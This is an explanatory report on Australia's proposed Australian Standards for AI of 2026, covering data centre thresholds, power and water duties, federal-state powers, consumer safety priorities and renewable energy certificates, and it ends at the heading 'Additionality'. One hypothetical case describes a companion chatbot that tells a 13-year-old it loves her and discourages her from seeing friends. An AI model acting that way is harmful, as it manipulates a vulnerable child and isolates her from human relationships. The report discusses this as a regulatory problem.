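The Australian Standards for AI would be law from the start, unlike the documents usually called "standards" in Australia. Those come from Standards Australia, a non-government body whose committees agree on technical specifications, such as those for electrical wiring. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, as state electrical safety laws do for the wiring rules. The Act could still refer to a technical standard on a point of detail, such as how a data centre must measure its water use.

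The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 was only advice. The industry department has since replaced it, but in August 2026 the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth still listed it among the instruments in operation, in *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*.

The mandatory guardrails that the government dropped would have applied to high-risk AI in any industry. According to Chambers and Partners' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, the government preferred to have organisations decide whether a system was high-risk by judging how severe and widespread its harm could be, rather than by checking it against a list of fields such as employment or law enforcement. A hospital that used AI to rank patients for surgery might have had to follow the guardrails even if the software ran on one small server. Under the Australian Standards for AI, the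 hospital would have no duties unless it also ran a large data centre or trained large models.

Corrs Chambers Westgarth told clients that the standards are "not a reboot" of the guardrails proposed in 2024. ACCAN's *Communications consumer peak body welcomes AI guardrails to harness benefits, manage risk* (2026) still uses the word "guardrails", but for the consumer safety priorities of 20 July, which are separate from both the standards and the 2024 proposal.

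### What would make the standards mandatory

A mandatory rule normally needs four things in law: a duty, a person who owes it, a regulator who can check compliance, and a penalty for a breach. The digital duty of care, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, has all four, while the standards so far have only parts of them.

| Element | Digital duty of care | Data centre duties | AI training conditions |
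|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Reduce foreseeable risks of harm to users | Announced for power, grid costs, water and location; exact tests still open | Topics announced; exact conditions still open |
| Who owes it | Online services, including games, apps and AI chatbots, but not low-risk sites | Large data centres; final size threshold not set | Companies training models in Australia; final definition not set |
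| Regulator | eSafety Commissioner | None named | A new regulator for frontier AI safety; none named for the other conditions |
| Penalty | Up to 5% of global revenue | None set | "Significant" penalties promised for safety breaches; no amounts |

The duties are the most developed part of the standards. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that the proposals covered data centres of 30 MW or more and companies doing "high-capacity" training, which would have to report certain AI incidents to federal authorities. The article referred to "draft standards" that would impose legal requirements, but PM&C had published a "proposed set of requirements" for comment.

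Enforcement has had much less attention. The day after the July speech, Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) noted in *From Principles to Power Points* that the government had not explained how penalties would work or how the standards would fit with existing law. In August, Mansour and colleagues expected the energy duties to work through grid connections, with network companies refusing to sign a connection agreement until the developer had shown that it complied. New South Wales had said it would legislate for this, and the company that runs the state's transmission network had already adopted such a policy for several of the proposed obligations.

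Refusing a connection would be a powerful sanction before a data centre opens, because the centre cannot run without electricity, but it would be less useful later. If the owner signed a contract for a new wind farm, got connected, and let the contract lapse three years later, someone would need the authority to fine the owner or limit the centre's electricity supply. A network company would also struggle to enforce the conditions on AI training, because it can measure a centre's electricity use but cannot tell whether a novelist agreed to the use of her book.

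### A bank, a chatbot and a training site

Suppose a bank builds a small model from its past loans, and the model gives women lower credit scores than men with the same finances. The standards would not require anyone to make the scores fair, because the bank isn't running a large data centre and building a credit model takes far too little computing to resemble the training described in the consultation. This would still be true if the bank rented computers in a large data centre, though the centre's operator might have to underwrite new power supply.

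Mansour and colleagues told businesses that privacy, consumer protection, anti-discrimination and industry-specific rules would continue alongside the new framework. A woman who was refused a loan, for example, could complain of sex discrimination. The bank also answers to APRA, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers and has set out what it expects of their boards on AI.

From 10 December 2026, a further rule requires companies to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. According to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, the policies must list the kinds of information used and the types of decisions made. The applicant might learn that a program used her income and address, but the policy would not tell her that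 the program disadvantages women. She would have to suspect discrimination and find evidence. If lending had counted as high-risk under the dropped guardrails, the bank itself would have had to test the program.

In the second case, a 13-year-old spends her evenings with a companion chatbot that says it loves her and discourages her from seeing her friends. The standards might govern how much power and water the chatbot's data centre uses, but not what the chatbot tells her.

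The digital duty of care does cover what the chatbot tells her. In October the House of Representatives added an amendment by Kate Chaney about chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explained that services would have to protect children from such chatbots, but children could still use other AI chatbots. A homework assistant would therefore remain legal. It is less clear whether the amendment would cover a general-purpose assistant that a lonely child comes to treat as her closest friend, although the company never designed it for that. The company could argue that it doesn't, and the outcome would depend on whether the company should have foreseen the risk.

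The girl's family would also gain a way to seek compensation. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quoted the legal academic Tina Popa, who noted that the original framework gave individuals no dedicated right to seek it. The Greens secured a right to sue in return for their votes in the Senate.

But the duty doesn't take effect for a year, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Until then, the family would have to rely on older rules, including those the eSafety Commissioner introduced in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that the commissioner's concerns included chatbots that encouraged suicide or held sexually explicit conversations. Those concerns less clearly cover a chatbot that fosters emotional dependence without doing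 either. The new duty will eventually replace the existing industry codes and standards, as Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* explained.

The third case is a company that builds a 200 MW site to train a large AI model, the kind of project the standards are for. At full power all year, the site would use 1,752,000 MWh, which the company would have to match under the net-generator rule. The company would also have to meet the other power and water duties and the conditions on AI training. If the model counted as frontier AI, the safeguards announced in November would apply too.

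As of early December 2026, none of these federal duties is in force, so the company would need only the approvals and grid connection that any data centre needs. Once the site is running, the bank and the chatbot company could both build products on its model. The conditions on training might make the model safer, but they would not determine whether the bank's lending decisions were fair.

### The consumer safety priorities of 20 July

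The government is addressing harms from AI use mainly through the five priorities that Wells and colleagues announced five days after the speech. PM&C described the standards as complementing these priorities, so the omission of most uses of AI from the consultation paper was deliberate. Progress on the priorities has been uneven since July.

| Priority | Lead minister | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Minister for Communications | Passed on 25 November; takes effect in a year |
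| Privacy | Attorney-General | Draft bill released on 31 August; comments closed on 18 September |
| AI safety at work | Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations | Under discussion in a forum with employers and unions |
| Consumer law | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury | Promise to examine options |
| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Promise to develop a framework, with no date |

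The privacy bill could affect the most businesses. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia’s Privacy Act reforms* called it the more substantial of two rounds of reform. The bill would introduce a "fair and reasonable" test for collecting and using personal information and strengthen the rules on consent. MLex's *Australia unveils draft second tranche of changes to privacy laws* (2026) noted that people could also ask large social media and search platforms to delete their data. The woman in the first case could not use that right against her bank, but she might be able to argue that the bank's use of her data was unfair.

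No comparable federal bill covers workplace safety. In August the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth found no plan to change workplace law, and saw little pressure for a change because the employment department had found no broad upheaval in the labour market. New South Wales has a specific law that requires businesses to ensure that "digital work systems", including AI, do not put workers' health and safety at risk, for example by setting a dangerous pace in a warehouse. People with workplace safety entry permits can inspect the systems at 48 hours' notice.

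The consumer law priority appears to contradict the government's earlier position, but the two are compatible if the consumer regulator can enforce the current law and that law has gaps. Treasury (2025) reported that the regulator had the tools it needed to manage risks from AI products, and proposed only minor changes to make the law clearer. Nine months later, ministers promised to examine "surveillance pricing" and AI agents that shop for people. A regulator may be able to punish a shop for lying about its prices, for example, but have no rule to enforce against charging a customer more because her data suggests she is desperate.

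Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, argued that most of the list was old policy that the government had delayed for months or years. It had committed to a digital duty of care in late 2024, and to consultation on privacy the same year. The rules on automated decisions went back to a July 2023 recommendation from the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. Fraser thought the duty of care was the most promising item, but wondered whether the government could deliver it. Parliament passed it four months later. More than three years after the royal commission's recommendation, the government had promised a framework for automated decisions but given no date for it, so his complaint about delay still applies there.

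The duty of care may not last, either. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that Opposition Leader Angus Taylor called it an attack on free speech and promised to repeal it if his party won the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, also warned that vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. By contrast, Davis (2026), a law researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, called the September draft's protections narrow. If Taylor won and had the votes in both houses, he could remove the duty within months of its start.

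### The claim to be first in the world

In the July speech, Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single national framework. The same day's media release claimed more specifically that no other government had legislated a framework for "large data centres and AI training".

In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI*, the legal academic Matulionyte (2026) called the claim in Albanese's speech overstated because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024. She read the claim as covering AI issues in general. But the sentences just before it are about the location, energy and water use of data centres, so Albanese may have meant only those issues.

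If he did mean AI in general, Matulionyte is right. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses of AI across its member countries, and its rules on general-purpose models were in force by September 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea's national law, the AI Basic Act, covers "high-impact" AI systems, although Matulionyte considers its rules much less strict than the EU's. Both laws address lending decisions like the bank's. The EU lists the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and South Korea counts loan screening as high-impact. Australia would still be behind both on such decisions after passing its standards.

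The release's claim is easier to defend, because the EU and South Korean laws mainly regulate AI systems and the companies that develop or use them. Neither requires data centres to underwrite power stations or pay for water pipes. The EU requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, but under separate energy efficiency rules. Australia could therefore be the first country with one national law that combines binding energy, water and location duties for data centres with conditions on AI training.

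Even that depends on Parliament passing the law before another country passes something similar. "Single" also needs qualifying, because a developer in Queensland, for example, would still deal with at least two governments. Mansour and colleagues explained that developers would have to comply with the federal standards as well as the usual state planning and environmental approvals.

### Real regulation or infrastructure policy

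Many lawyers saw the July announcement as a return to real regulation. Mansour and colleagues thought the most important change was that voluntary duties under the Data Centre Expectations would become enforceable. Baker McKenzie told clients that "purpose-built AI regulation in Australia is back on the horizon", and expected the standards to guide responsible use of AI as well as regulate data centres. Gadens advised both developers and organisations that deploy AI tools to prepare for a mandatory national framework.

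Others saw the plan as mostly infrastructure policy. Gilbert + Tobin summarised it as a national framework for large-scale data centres. CRN's *Industry responds to Government's proposed AI standards and data centre rules* found no detail on AI models, data protection or ethical practices. The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* supported Albanese's defence of creators but argued that the standards must also deal with AI systems, particularly in government decisions, workplaces, health and justice.

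The September consultation paper supports the second group on scope. Its headings are about data centres and AI training, with no section on how banks, hospitals or employers use AI. The standards would apply to far fewer organisations than the old guardrails, although they cover subjects the guardrails did not, such as water and electricity. Corrs Chambers Westgarth had called the standards broader than the guardrails because they would reach across energy, copyright, the workforce, education and national security. Albanese discussed all those subjects in his speech, but other ministers kept responsibility for most of them, and the firm expected no change to workplace law.

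The first group has a good argument about legal force, because a developer that ignores the Expectations loses priority with federal officials, whereas one that breaks the new law could lose its grid connection or pay a penalty. "Infrastructure policy" is also too narrow a description of the legislation expected in 2027, since the November plan for frontier AI would require companies to let independent experts evaluate their models. Those safeguards are for developers of the most capable models, so they still wouldn't cover an employer that used a much simpler program to reject job applicants.

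Albanese defended a limited law by arguing that trying to cover every risk could drive investment away. The government can also reasonably argue that a bank should not need a special AI law against discrimination. Fraser objected that the government had never acknowledged contradicting its earlier position that existing laws were inadequate. For example, discrimination law already forbids the unfair result from the bank's model, but the announced standards would not require the bank to look for bias before a customer complained.

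## Which data centres are covered, and how powers are shared with the states

In July the government promised duties for "large" data centres without a figure for large. The September consultation paper proposed one. According to Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, the duties would increase with size:

| Size | Proposed federal duties |
|---|---|
| Below 30 MW | None |
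| 30 to 100 MW | Baseline energy and water requirements |
| Above 100 MW, or a combined portfolio of 150 MW | Heavier obligations covering community engagement and workforce development |

International Business Times also reported the 30 MW floor. The upper tier and the portfolio figure come only from Mills's account, so they are less certain. All the figures are provisional because PM&C asked for views on the thresholds for different types of data centre.

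A 30 MW centre running at full power all year would use 262,800 MWh, about a fifteenth of what all the data centres on the main eastern and southern grid used in 2024. The lower threshold would therefore exempt some large centres. Because the upper threshold is based on power rather than location, a 110 MW centre in a remote industrial zone would have a federal duty to consult its neighbours, but a 90 MW centre beside a housing estate would not. State planning law may still require consultation in both places.

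### How to measure a data centre's size

Mills gives the tiers in megawatts but does not specify what the megawatts measure. They could measure connection capacity (the most power a site may take from the grid), IT load (the power that goes to the computers, excluding cooling and lighting) or average draw (the energy used in a year divided by the hours in the year).

A hypothetical data centre has a 40 MW grid connection. At full load, its computers use 28 MW and its cooling and other equipment use 8 MW, but the computers are rarely all busy, so the site averages 22 MW over the year. A 30 MW threshold would cover this centre if it applied to connection capacity, but not if it applied to the computers' maximum load or the site's average draw.

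A test based on IT load can perversely cover an efficient centre but not a wasteful one that takes the same power from the grid. Suppose a second centre also draws 36 MW at full load, but has better cooling, so 32 MW goes to computers and only 4 MW to everything else. It would be over the threshold, while the first centre would be under it.

Average draw is a good guide to how much generation a data centre needs. But nobody knows it until the centre has run for a year, which is too late to influence where the centre is built or how it connects to the network. The average also doesn't show peaks in demand, and the network has to be big enough to meet them on the hottest afternoon.

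Connection capacity is easier to administer because it is written into an agreement before the centre opens. New South Wales already uses it in its proposals. But it counts spare capacity the owner may never use. The most workable law would probably use connection capacity to decide which centres are covered, and actual consumption to decide how much new power each owner must pay for.

The 30 MW and 100 MW thresholds also appear in a draft rule from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the National Electricity Rules that are binding in the eastern and southern electricity market. The draft aims to keep large loads connected when the grid is disturbed. PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* reported that the technical standards would apply automatically to centres of 100 MW or more, and to smaller ones at the network company's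 discretion. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AEMC wanted to raise the threshold for large loads from 5 MW to 30 MW so that the requirements would cover only projects likely to affect power system security.

The match may be a coincidence. If the federal government did choose its figures to fit the draft rule, developers would have one fewer threshold to track. But the size at which a data centre can destabilise the grid is a poor guide to the size at which it strains a town's water supply.

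### Campuses, expansions and centres that do no AI work

Suppose a company builds four 25 MW buildings on one campus. If each building counts as a data centre, all four are exempt, although together they can draw 100 MW. If the campus counts as one site, the company must meet the baseline duties, and a fifth building would take it into the top tier. Even if the law measured connection capacity, the company could stay exempt by asking for four connections or putting each building in a separate subsidiary. To prevent this, the law would need to add up the capacity of buildings that share a site and a parent company.

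The portfolio test partly addresses this problem by adding up capacity across sites, but it isn't clear whether sites below 30 MW count. If they do, a company with eight 20 MW centres in different cities would have a 160 MW portfolio, and could have community and workforce duties at centres too small for the baseline energy and water rules. If they don't, companies could still avoid the duties by building small centres.

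Expansions raise a different problem, for example when an owner adds 10 MW to a 25 MW centre that has run for ten years. If only the addition counts, it is exempt, and so is each later 10 MW addition. If the whole site counts, the owner might have to underwrite new power for computers installed long before the law. Parliament could instead count the whole site when deciding whether the law applies, but impose duties only on the added capacity. That would fit Albanese's reference in July to the "next generation" of large centres, but the government has not committed to it.

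Many developers also build in stages. In *Power, planning & data centres*, the lawyers Miechel and Camenzuli (2026) gave the example of a site that could support 500 MW or more where the developer needs only 100 MW at first. Consultation with neighbours is most useful if it covers the full 500 MW, because it is hard to object to later buildings once the earlier ones are up. But the energy duty is better tied to what the developer actually builds, because plans often fall through. According to the Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), developers have cancelled around 36% of the data centre projects that the market operator had on record a year earlier.

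The rules would probably cover a 40 MW data centre that stores bank records and streams films but does no AI work. The law firm Maddocks described the July plan as setting rules on where large "AI data centres" could be built, but the August and September documents refer to large data centres in general and treat AI training separately. The broader scope is sensible because a data centre uses the same power and water whatever its computers are doing.

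Who owns the computers might matter more. Mansour and colleagues expected the standards to leave out small edge sites and computers on a firm's own premises, as the Data Centre Expectations do. A bank might then avoid duties on its own 35 MW computing hall, but pay for them through its rent if it moved the same machines to a commercial centre, though few firms have a hall that big. IT Brief Australia reported a broader complaint from the industry group Data Centres Australia that commercial centres' energy and water use is visible and regulated, while computing on firms' own premises is largely invisible at a national level. The group asked the government to include such computing in future policy. A size threshold that ignored ownership would cover the largest of these halls, but reporting rules would be a better way to find out about the rest.

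### Who approves a data centre now

No single government can approve a data centre from start to finish.

| Decision | Who makes it | When a project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning consent | State government for major projects; often the local council for smaller ones | Nearly always |
| Electricity connection | Network company, under market rules | To draw power from the grid |
| Water and sewerage connection | Water utility | To use mains water or sewers |
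| Environmental licence, for example for backup generators | State environment regulator | Depends on the state and the equipment |
| Federal environmental approval | Federal environment minister | If the project could significantly affect a federally protected matter, such as a threatened species |
| Foreign investment approval | Federal Treasurer, advised by the Foreign Investment Review Board | For many foreign purchases of land or businesses |

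The states handle planning differently. Gilbert + Tobin noted that New South Wales treats large data centres as state significant developments, Victoria commonly sends major proposals to a minister for assessment, and South Australia has an essential infrastructure pathway.

These decisions also depend on each other. Miechel and Camenzuli explained that a developer generally can't get planning consent without showing that electricity and other essential services are available, or that adequate arrangements are in place to provide them. A delay at the network company can therefore hold up a project that the state government and the council both support, and faster federal approvals wouldn't shorten that delay.

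The Data Centre Expectations had little force on their own because the states handle most development approvals. *NSW draws the line* (Thomas, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) argued that the Expectations' practical effect always depended on states adopting them. An Act would give the Commonwealth its own legal means of influencing data centre development.

### The constitutional powers behind a federal Act

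The federal Parliament has no specific power over land use, water supply or electricity, so the Act has to rest on other powers. The obvious one is the corporations power, which covers foreign corporations and trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. The High Court read this power broadly in 2006, when it upheld a national workplace law that several states had challenged. On that reading, Parliament could order a data centre company to secure new power supply, limit its use of drinking water or publish its consumption. A data centre that a state department ran for itself would be harder to regulate under this power, because the department is not a corporation.

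Other powers could support parts of the Act. The external affairs power lets Parliament pass laws to carry out treaties, and in 1983 the High Court relied partly on it to uphold a federal law that stopped Tasmania from building a dam. Australia's climate treaties might support a clean energy duty, but they would do little to support a duty to train apprentices. Parliament could also tax large data centres, or give the states money on condition that they meet agreed standards.

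Without a state's consent, Parliament would find it much harder to make that state's planning minister approve a suitable site within a set time. The Commonwealth can therefore add conditions more easily than it can deliver the faster approvals Albanese offered investors.

The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, had maintained that the Commonwealth could override states that would not require data centres to add renewable power. Mansour and colleagues doubted this but gave no constitutional reason. Bowen's position seems reasonable for duties the Commonwealth places directly on corporations. It is weaker for changes to the national electricity law, which works through matching state laws and depends on cooperation between governments.

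That difference affects which route the government takes. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) described two ways to implement the AEMC's advice on data centres. Governments could put the renewable energy obligation in a federal Act and the remaining measures in the National Electricity Rules, or put everything in the national electricity law and rules. According to w.media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements*, energy ministers had voted in July to develop rule changes, but Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed them. Mallesons thought Queensland's opposition made a federal Act more likely.

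Another advantage of the Act is that it could cover data centres in Perth. A duty written only into the National Electricity Rules wouldn't apply to them, because those rules don't govern Western Australia's main grid. But the AEMC left the choice to governments, which could use legislation, new rules or both.

### What National Cabinet agreed on 26 August

The Commonwealth had said it would legislate before the nine leaders met in Sydney, so the meeting was about how far the states would cooperate.

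The states accepted the general idea. National Cabinet's communique attributes only two points on AI directly to all the leaders: that AI is a "generational opportunity" if properly harnessed, and that the energy, water and land-use effects of large data centres need managing. Most of the rest describes what the Commonwealth will do, including introducing a framework of "minimum requirements" and supporting skills and training. All nine leaders approved the text, so it would be hard for them to object to national standards in principle, but a premier who later opposed a particular water limit would not be breaking any promise in it.

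The leaders' agreement on data centres is less firm than their agreement on guns in the same communique. They signed an updated National Firearms Agreement with specific changes, such as making citizenship a condition of a firearms licence, subject to agreed exceptions. For data centres, they set no threshold, named no regulator and did not explain how a company would prove that it complied. They also left out the proposed requirement for renewable power, which had divided them for weeks.

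The promise most important to the states was that federal legislation would "complement, not duplicate" their planning and approval processes. If New South Wales required a data centre to use recycled water and report its consumption every quarter, for example, a federal regulator could accept the state's approval as proof that the centre meets the national water standard. Alternatively, it could apply a separate national test but use the same meter readings. Or it could require its own test, forms and inspection, and the company would then benefit very little from the promise.

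Lawyers at Gilbert + Tobin wrote in July that the framework was intended to replace the piecemeal approach of different governments, but after the August meeting, fellow lawyers Mansour and colleagues expected the standards to apply on top of state planning regimes. The later reading is closer to the communique, and the headings of PM&C's consultation paper repeat the communique's promise about state processes almost word for word.

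### New South Wales and Victoria

Some states were "not waiting for a national consensus", according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026). New South Wales had the most at stake. Thomas and colleagues counted more than 60 data centres operating or under construction there, and another 20 major projects worth A$51.4 billion in the planning system.

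On 17 August, nine days before National Cabinet met, the state published guidelines that promise a planning assessment within 75 days for projects that meet them. To qualify, a developer has to meet high environmental standards, avoid adding to other consumers' costs, fund extra energy and water supply, improve local infrastructure and amenity, support local suppliers and train workers. A developer that falls short can still apply for planning consent, but without the promise of a 75-day assessment. Miechel and Camenzuli noted that the state had yet to say which of these commitments would become enforceable once a project was approved.

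New South Wales's proposals for the electricity network would be compulsory. A bill introduced on 5 August would let the state energy minister control grid access for sites with a connection of at least 5 MW, or a higher minimum set by regulation. The detailed rules, which include new network charges and a duty to cut power use when the grid is under stress, are intended for data centres with a rated connection capacity of at least 15 MW. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper* (2026), that threshold would capture effectively every data centre that goes through the state significant development process. A 20 MW centre in Sydney would face the state's network rules but none of the proposed federal duties on data centres.

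New South Wales also announced an Office of AI, in its Cabinet Office, to coordinate the state's response to AI. Like the federal office, it is at the centre of government. A company planning a large data centre in Sydney could end up dealing with both offices.

Victoria followed in September with its Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan. The plan creates a data centre category in the planning system and requires applications to be referred, or at least notified, on energy and water. It covers location, new energy supply, drinking water, and jobs and local benefits. The government intends to enforce it largely through existing law, under which breaching permit conditions can lead to enforcement orders, civil and criminal penalties, and the forfeiture of commercial benefits. It also promised to review the requirements without changing them unpredictably for projects already under way.

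In August, Miechel and Camenzuli grouped Victoria with Queensland as states proposing faster approvals and lighter regulation. That description now looks dated because Victoria plans to tighten its rules. The state relies more on its planning system, and less on new powers over the grid, than New South Wales does.

### A national minimum, with state rules on top

The states' thresholds still differ widely. Miechel and Camenzuli reported that South Australia applies its network cost and power-reduction requirements from 100 MW, while a Western Australian bill would charge for new or expanded transmission connections from 10 MW. A 50 MW project could count as large in Western Australia and New South Wales but fall below the threshold for South Australia's special rules.

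There is a good argument for narrowing these differences. The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* supported a national approach because it would stop one state from taking the benefits of data centres, or avoiding their costs, in ways that hurt the country as a whole. Without a national minimum, for instance, Queensland could choose not to require new power supply, and a company could build in Brisbane and draw on the grid the state shares with New South Wales and Victoria.

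Data centre rules would still differ between states. Bowen said in August that states could set stricter requirements than the national standard, and the communique's reference to "minimum requirements" suggests the same. Planning rules are the least likely to become uniform, because every state has its own planning Act and the Commonwealth has promised to leave those processes in place.

Electricity is more promising, because New South Wales has said it may let its own requirements lapse where national reforms make them unnecessary. Developers would then have one less set of forms to complete, but only if the national rules cover the same sites. With a federal threshold of 30 MW and a state threshold of 15 MW, New South Wales would have to either keep its rules for centres between those sizes or stop regulating them.

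## The duty to underwrite new power supply

A size threshold determines which data centres have the new duties. Of these duties, Albanese described the one to underwrite new power supply in the most detail. The case for it depends on how much electricity data centres are likely to need.

### Present and forecast demand

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the main eastern and southern grid. According to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026), about 165 data centres on that grid used around 5 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the year to June 2026, about 3% of the grid's total. New South Wales accounted for 66% of data centre demand and Victoria for 30%. Queensland, which has fought hardest against a renewables requirement, accounted for 1%.

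AEMO expects data centres to use 15 TWh, or 7.8% of the total, in the year to June 2030, and 34 TWh, or 13%, in the year to June 2036. Its previous forecast, which it described in *Digital demand surge*, did not reach 34 TWh until 2050. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), which presents the forecasts the firm made with AEMO, puts national demand from data centres in 2036 at 34.3 TWh, so almost all of it is on the one grid.

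The forecast could easily be wrong. Developers have 225 projects under way with a combined capacity of 67 gigawatts, but they often cancel projects, and a centre can take five to ten years to fill up after it opens. In the year to June 2026, data centres used on average about 27% of their grid connection capacity. The New Daily (2026) also reported that the forecast left out some projects proposed for Queensland and did not model the effect of a renewables duty.

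If electricity supply doesn't keep up with demand, other customers pay higher prices. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a federal investor in clean energy, modelled what would happen if data centres grew without additional renewable generation and storage. PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia’s clean energy* reported that wholesale prices could be 26% higher in New South Wales and 23% higher in Victoria by 2035 in this scenario, mainly because the grid would rely more on gas plants when demand is high.

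### Underwriting, net generation, renewable power and hourly matching

Albanese asked for several things in July that people often treat as one, although a company could do some without the others.

Companies usually underwrite a power plant through a power purchase agreement. For example, a data centre company might agree to buy a wind farm's output at an agreed price for 15 years. A bank then lends the developer the money to build the wind farm because those sales will provide income to repay the loan. A company can underwrite a plant of any size, using any fuel.

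A net generator has to at least match its own consumption, but the fuel could still be gas.

Because the grid mixes the output of every plant, its renewable power can't be traced to a particular user. Renewables made up 42.1% of the main grid's supply in the second quarter of 2026, according to Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026), so a data centre drawing on that grid physically ran on roughly that mix. A company that claims to use 100% renewable power has usually bought certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour that a renewable plant generated somewhere.

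Hour-by-hour matching, the strictest of the four, requires enough clean generation or stored clean energy to meet the centre's demand in every hour it runs. According to WattClarity's *Data centres, clean energy and net zero ambitions*, Google has committed to this by 2030, but formal methods for recording when each unit of energy was generated are still being developed.

Five imaginary data centres show how the tests come apart:

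| What the owner does | Underwrites new supply | Net generator | Renewable | Matched every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys certificates from a ten-year-old solar farm for all its use | No | No | On paper | No |
| Gets a gas plant built that generates as much as the centre uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gets a solar farm built that generates as much as the centre uses in a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the year | No |
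| Adds enough storage to that solar farm for every night and cloudy week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builds its own gas plant and never connects to the grid | Yes | Arguably | No | No |

An off-grid data centre neither draws power from the grid nor supplies any, so its owner could argue that it passes the net-generator test. A law written only for grid-connected centres would not cover it.

### A data centre that draws 100 MW

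A data centre that draws 100 MW on average uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm with a maximum output of 100 MW would generate far less, because it reaches its maximum only in strong sun. A plant's capacity factor is the amount it generates in a year as a share of what it would generate if it always ran at its maximum. Matching the centre's annual use would take 400 MW of solar at a capacity factor of 25% (100 ÷ 0.25), or about 286 MW of wind at 35% (100 ÷ 0.35). These capacity factors are assumptions, and the site matters a lot. At 20%, the solar farm would have to be 500 MW.

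On an average day, the 400 MW solar farm generates 2,400 MWh, which is exactly what the centre uses. Suppose the farm produces all of it in 10 hours. The centre uses 1,000 MWh in that time, and the other 1,400 MWh goes to other customers. For the remaining 14 hours, the centre takes 100 MW from other power stations. The farm generates as much as the centre uses over the year, but the grid still needs another source for that 100 MW every night.

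Covering a 14-hour night would take 1,400 MWh of storage. A battery that delivers 100 MW for two hours holds 200 MWh, so it would be empty by mid-evening. Batteries also lose some energy in charging and discharging. If the loss were 15%, the owner would have to put in about 1,650 MWh to get 1,400 MWh back, and would need about 440 MW of solar instead of 400 MW.

Covering bad weather would cost even more. If cloud cut the 400 MW farm's output to a third of its average for five days, the centre would be short of 8,000 MWh, almost the capacity of six 1,400 MWh batteries. Adding wind power would help on many nights, but not on calm ones. It would not be sensible to build six batteries of that size for one data centre when the rest of the grid could supply the shortfall. The argument is about who keeps that spare power available and who pays for it.

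### Certificates from new wind and solar farms

Energy ministers asked the AEMC how to turn the duty into law. It replied in July with a package of proposals, detailed in *Data centre energy obligation* (2026). The owner of a new data centre would have to obtain certificates from new renewable plants and hand them in each year to cover the previous year's consumption.

The certificates already exist as Renewable Electricity Guarantees of Origin (REGOs), and each can record which plant generated the megawatt-hour and when. The scheme opened in November 2025 for companies that wanted to support their green claims, but the Australian Energy Council's *Will data centres give REGOs life?* (2026) found that only one company had registered any certificates.

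The AEMC rejected hour-by-hour matching as unnecessarily complex and costly. Instead, owners would need separate certificates for peak and off-peak periods. If the peak ran from 4 pm to 10 pm, the 100 MW centre would use 600 MWh in those hours each day and need 219,000 peak certificates a year. A solar farm could supply few of them, so the owner would have to buy from wind farms, or charge an on-site battery at midday and draw less from the grid in the evening. This is better than a single annual total, but certificates from windy spring evenings could still cover electricity used during a calm week in winter.

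The percentage is undecided. The AEMC suggested, as one option, making data centres cover 70% of their load with new renewables and firming. Even if the whole 70% came from renewables, new generation would cover only 613,200 MWh of the 100 MW centre's 876,000 MWh, so the centre would not be the net generator Albanese promised. The industry group Data Centres Australia says its sector already voluntarily offsets 70% of its energy use and, as Hannam reported in RenewEconomy, expected the new policies to require 100%. Ireland requires new centres above a certain size to meet at least 80% of their annual demand with Irish renewable power, and gives them six years to comply. Germany requires 50%, rising to 100% in 2027.

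An owner who fell short would pay a penalty, perhaps double the market price of each missing certificate. If certificates cost A$20 each, an owner 100,000 certificates short would pay A$4 million, compared with A$2 million for complying. The AEMC also suggested letting owners postpone part of their obligation, for instance by a year while a wind farm was being built.

Buying certificates is not quite what Albanese meant by underwriting, since buying them one year at a time gives a bank much less confidence than a 15-year contract would. The AEMC considered making data centres sign contracts with new plants or invest in them directly, but companies told it this would slow construction and raise costs, particularly for smaller centres trying to match their demand exactly. The AEMC expects certificates to work because companies can include them in long-term contracts, as they did under an earlier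 national renewable energy target, and because certificate prices should rise until new plants are worth building.

The duty's cut-off date may matter more than its percentage, because the AEMC would apply the duty only to centres that connect after the law begins. If existing centres went from using 27% of their connection capacity to 70%, they would consume about 13 TWh a year, most of what AEMO forecasts for all data centres in 2030, and their owners would not have to buy any certificates. Many centres won't increase their use that fast, but a law for the "next generation" of data centres could still miss much of the growth that prompted it.

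### Additionality

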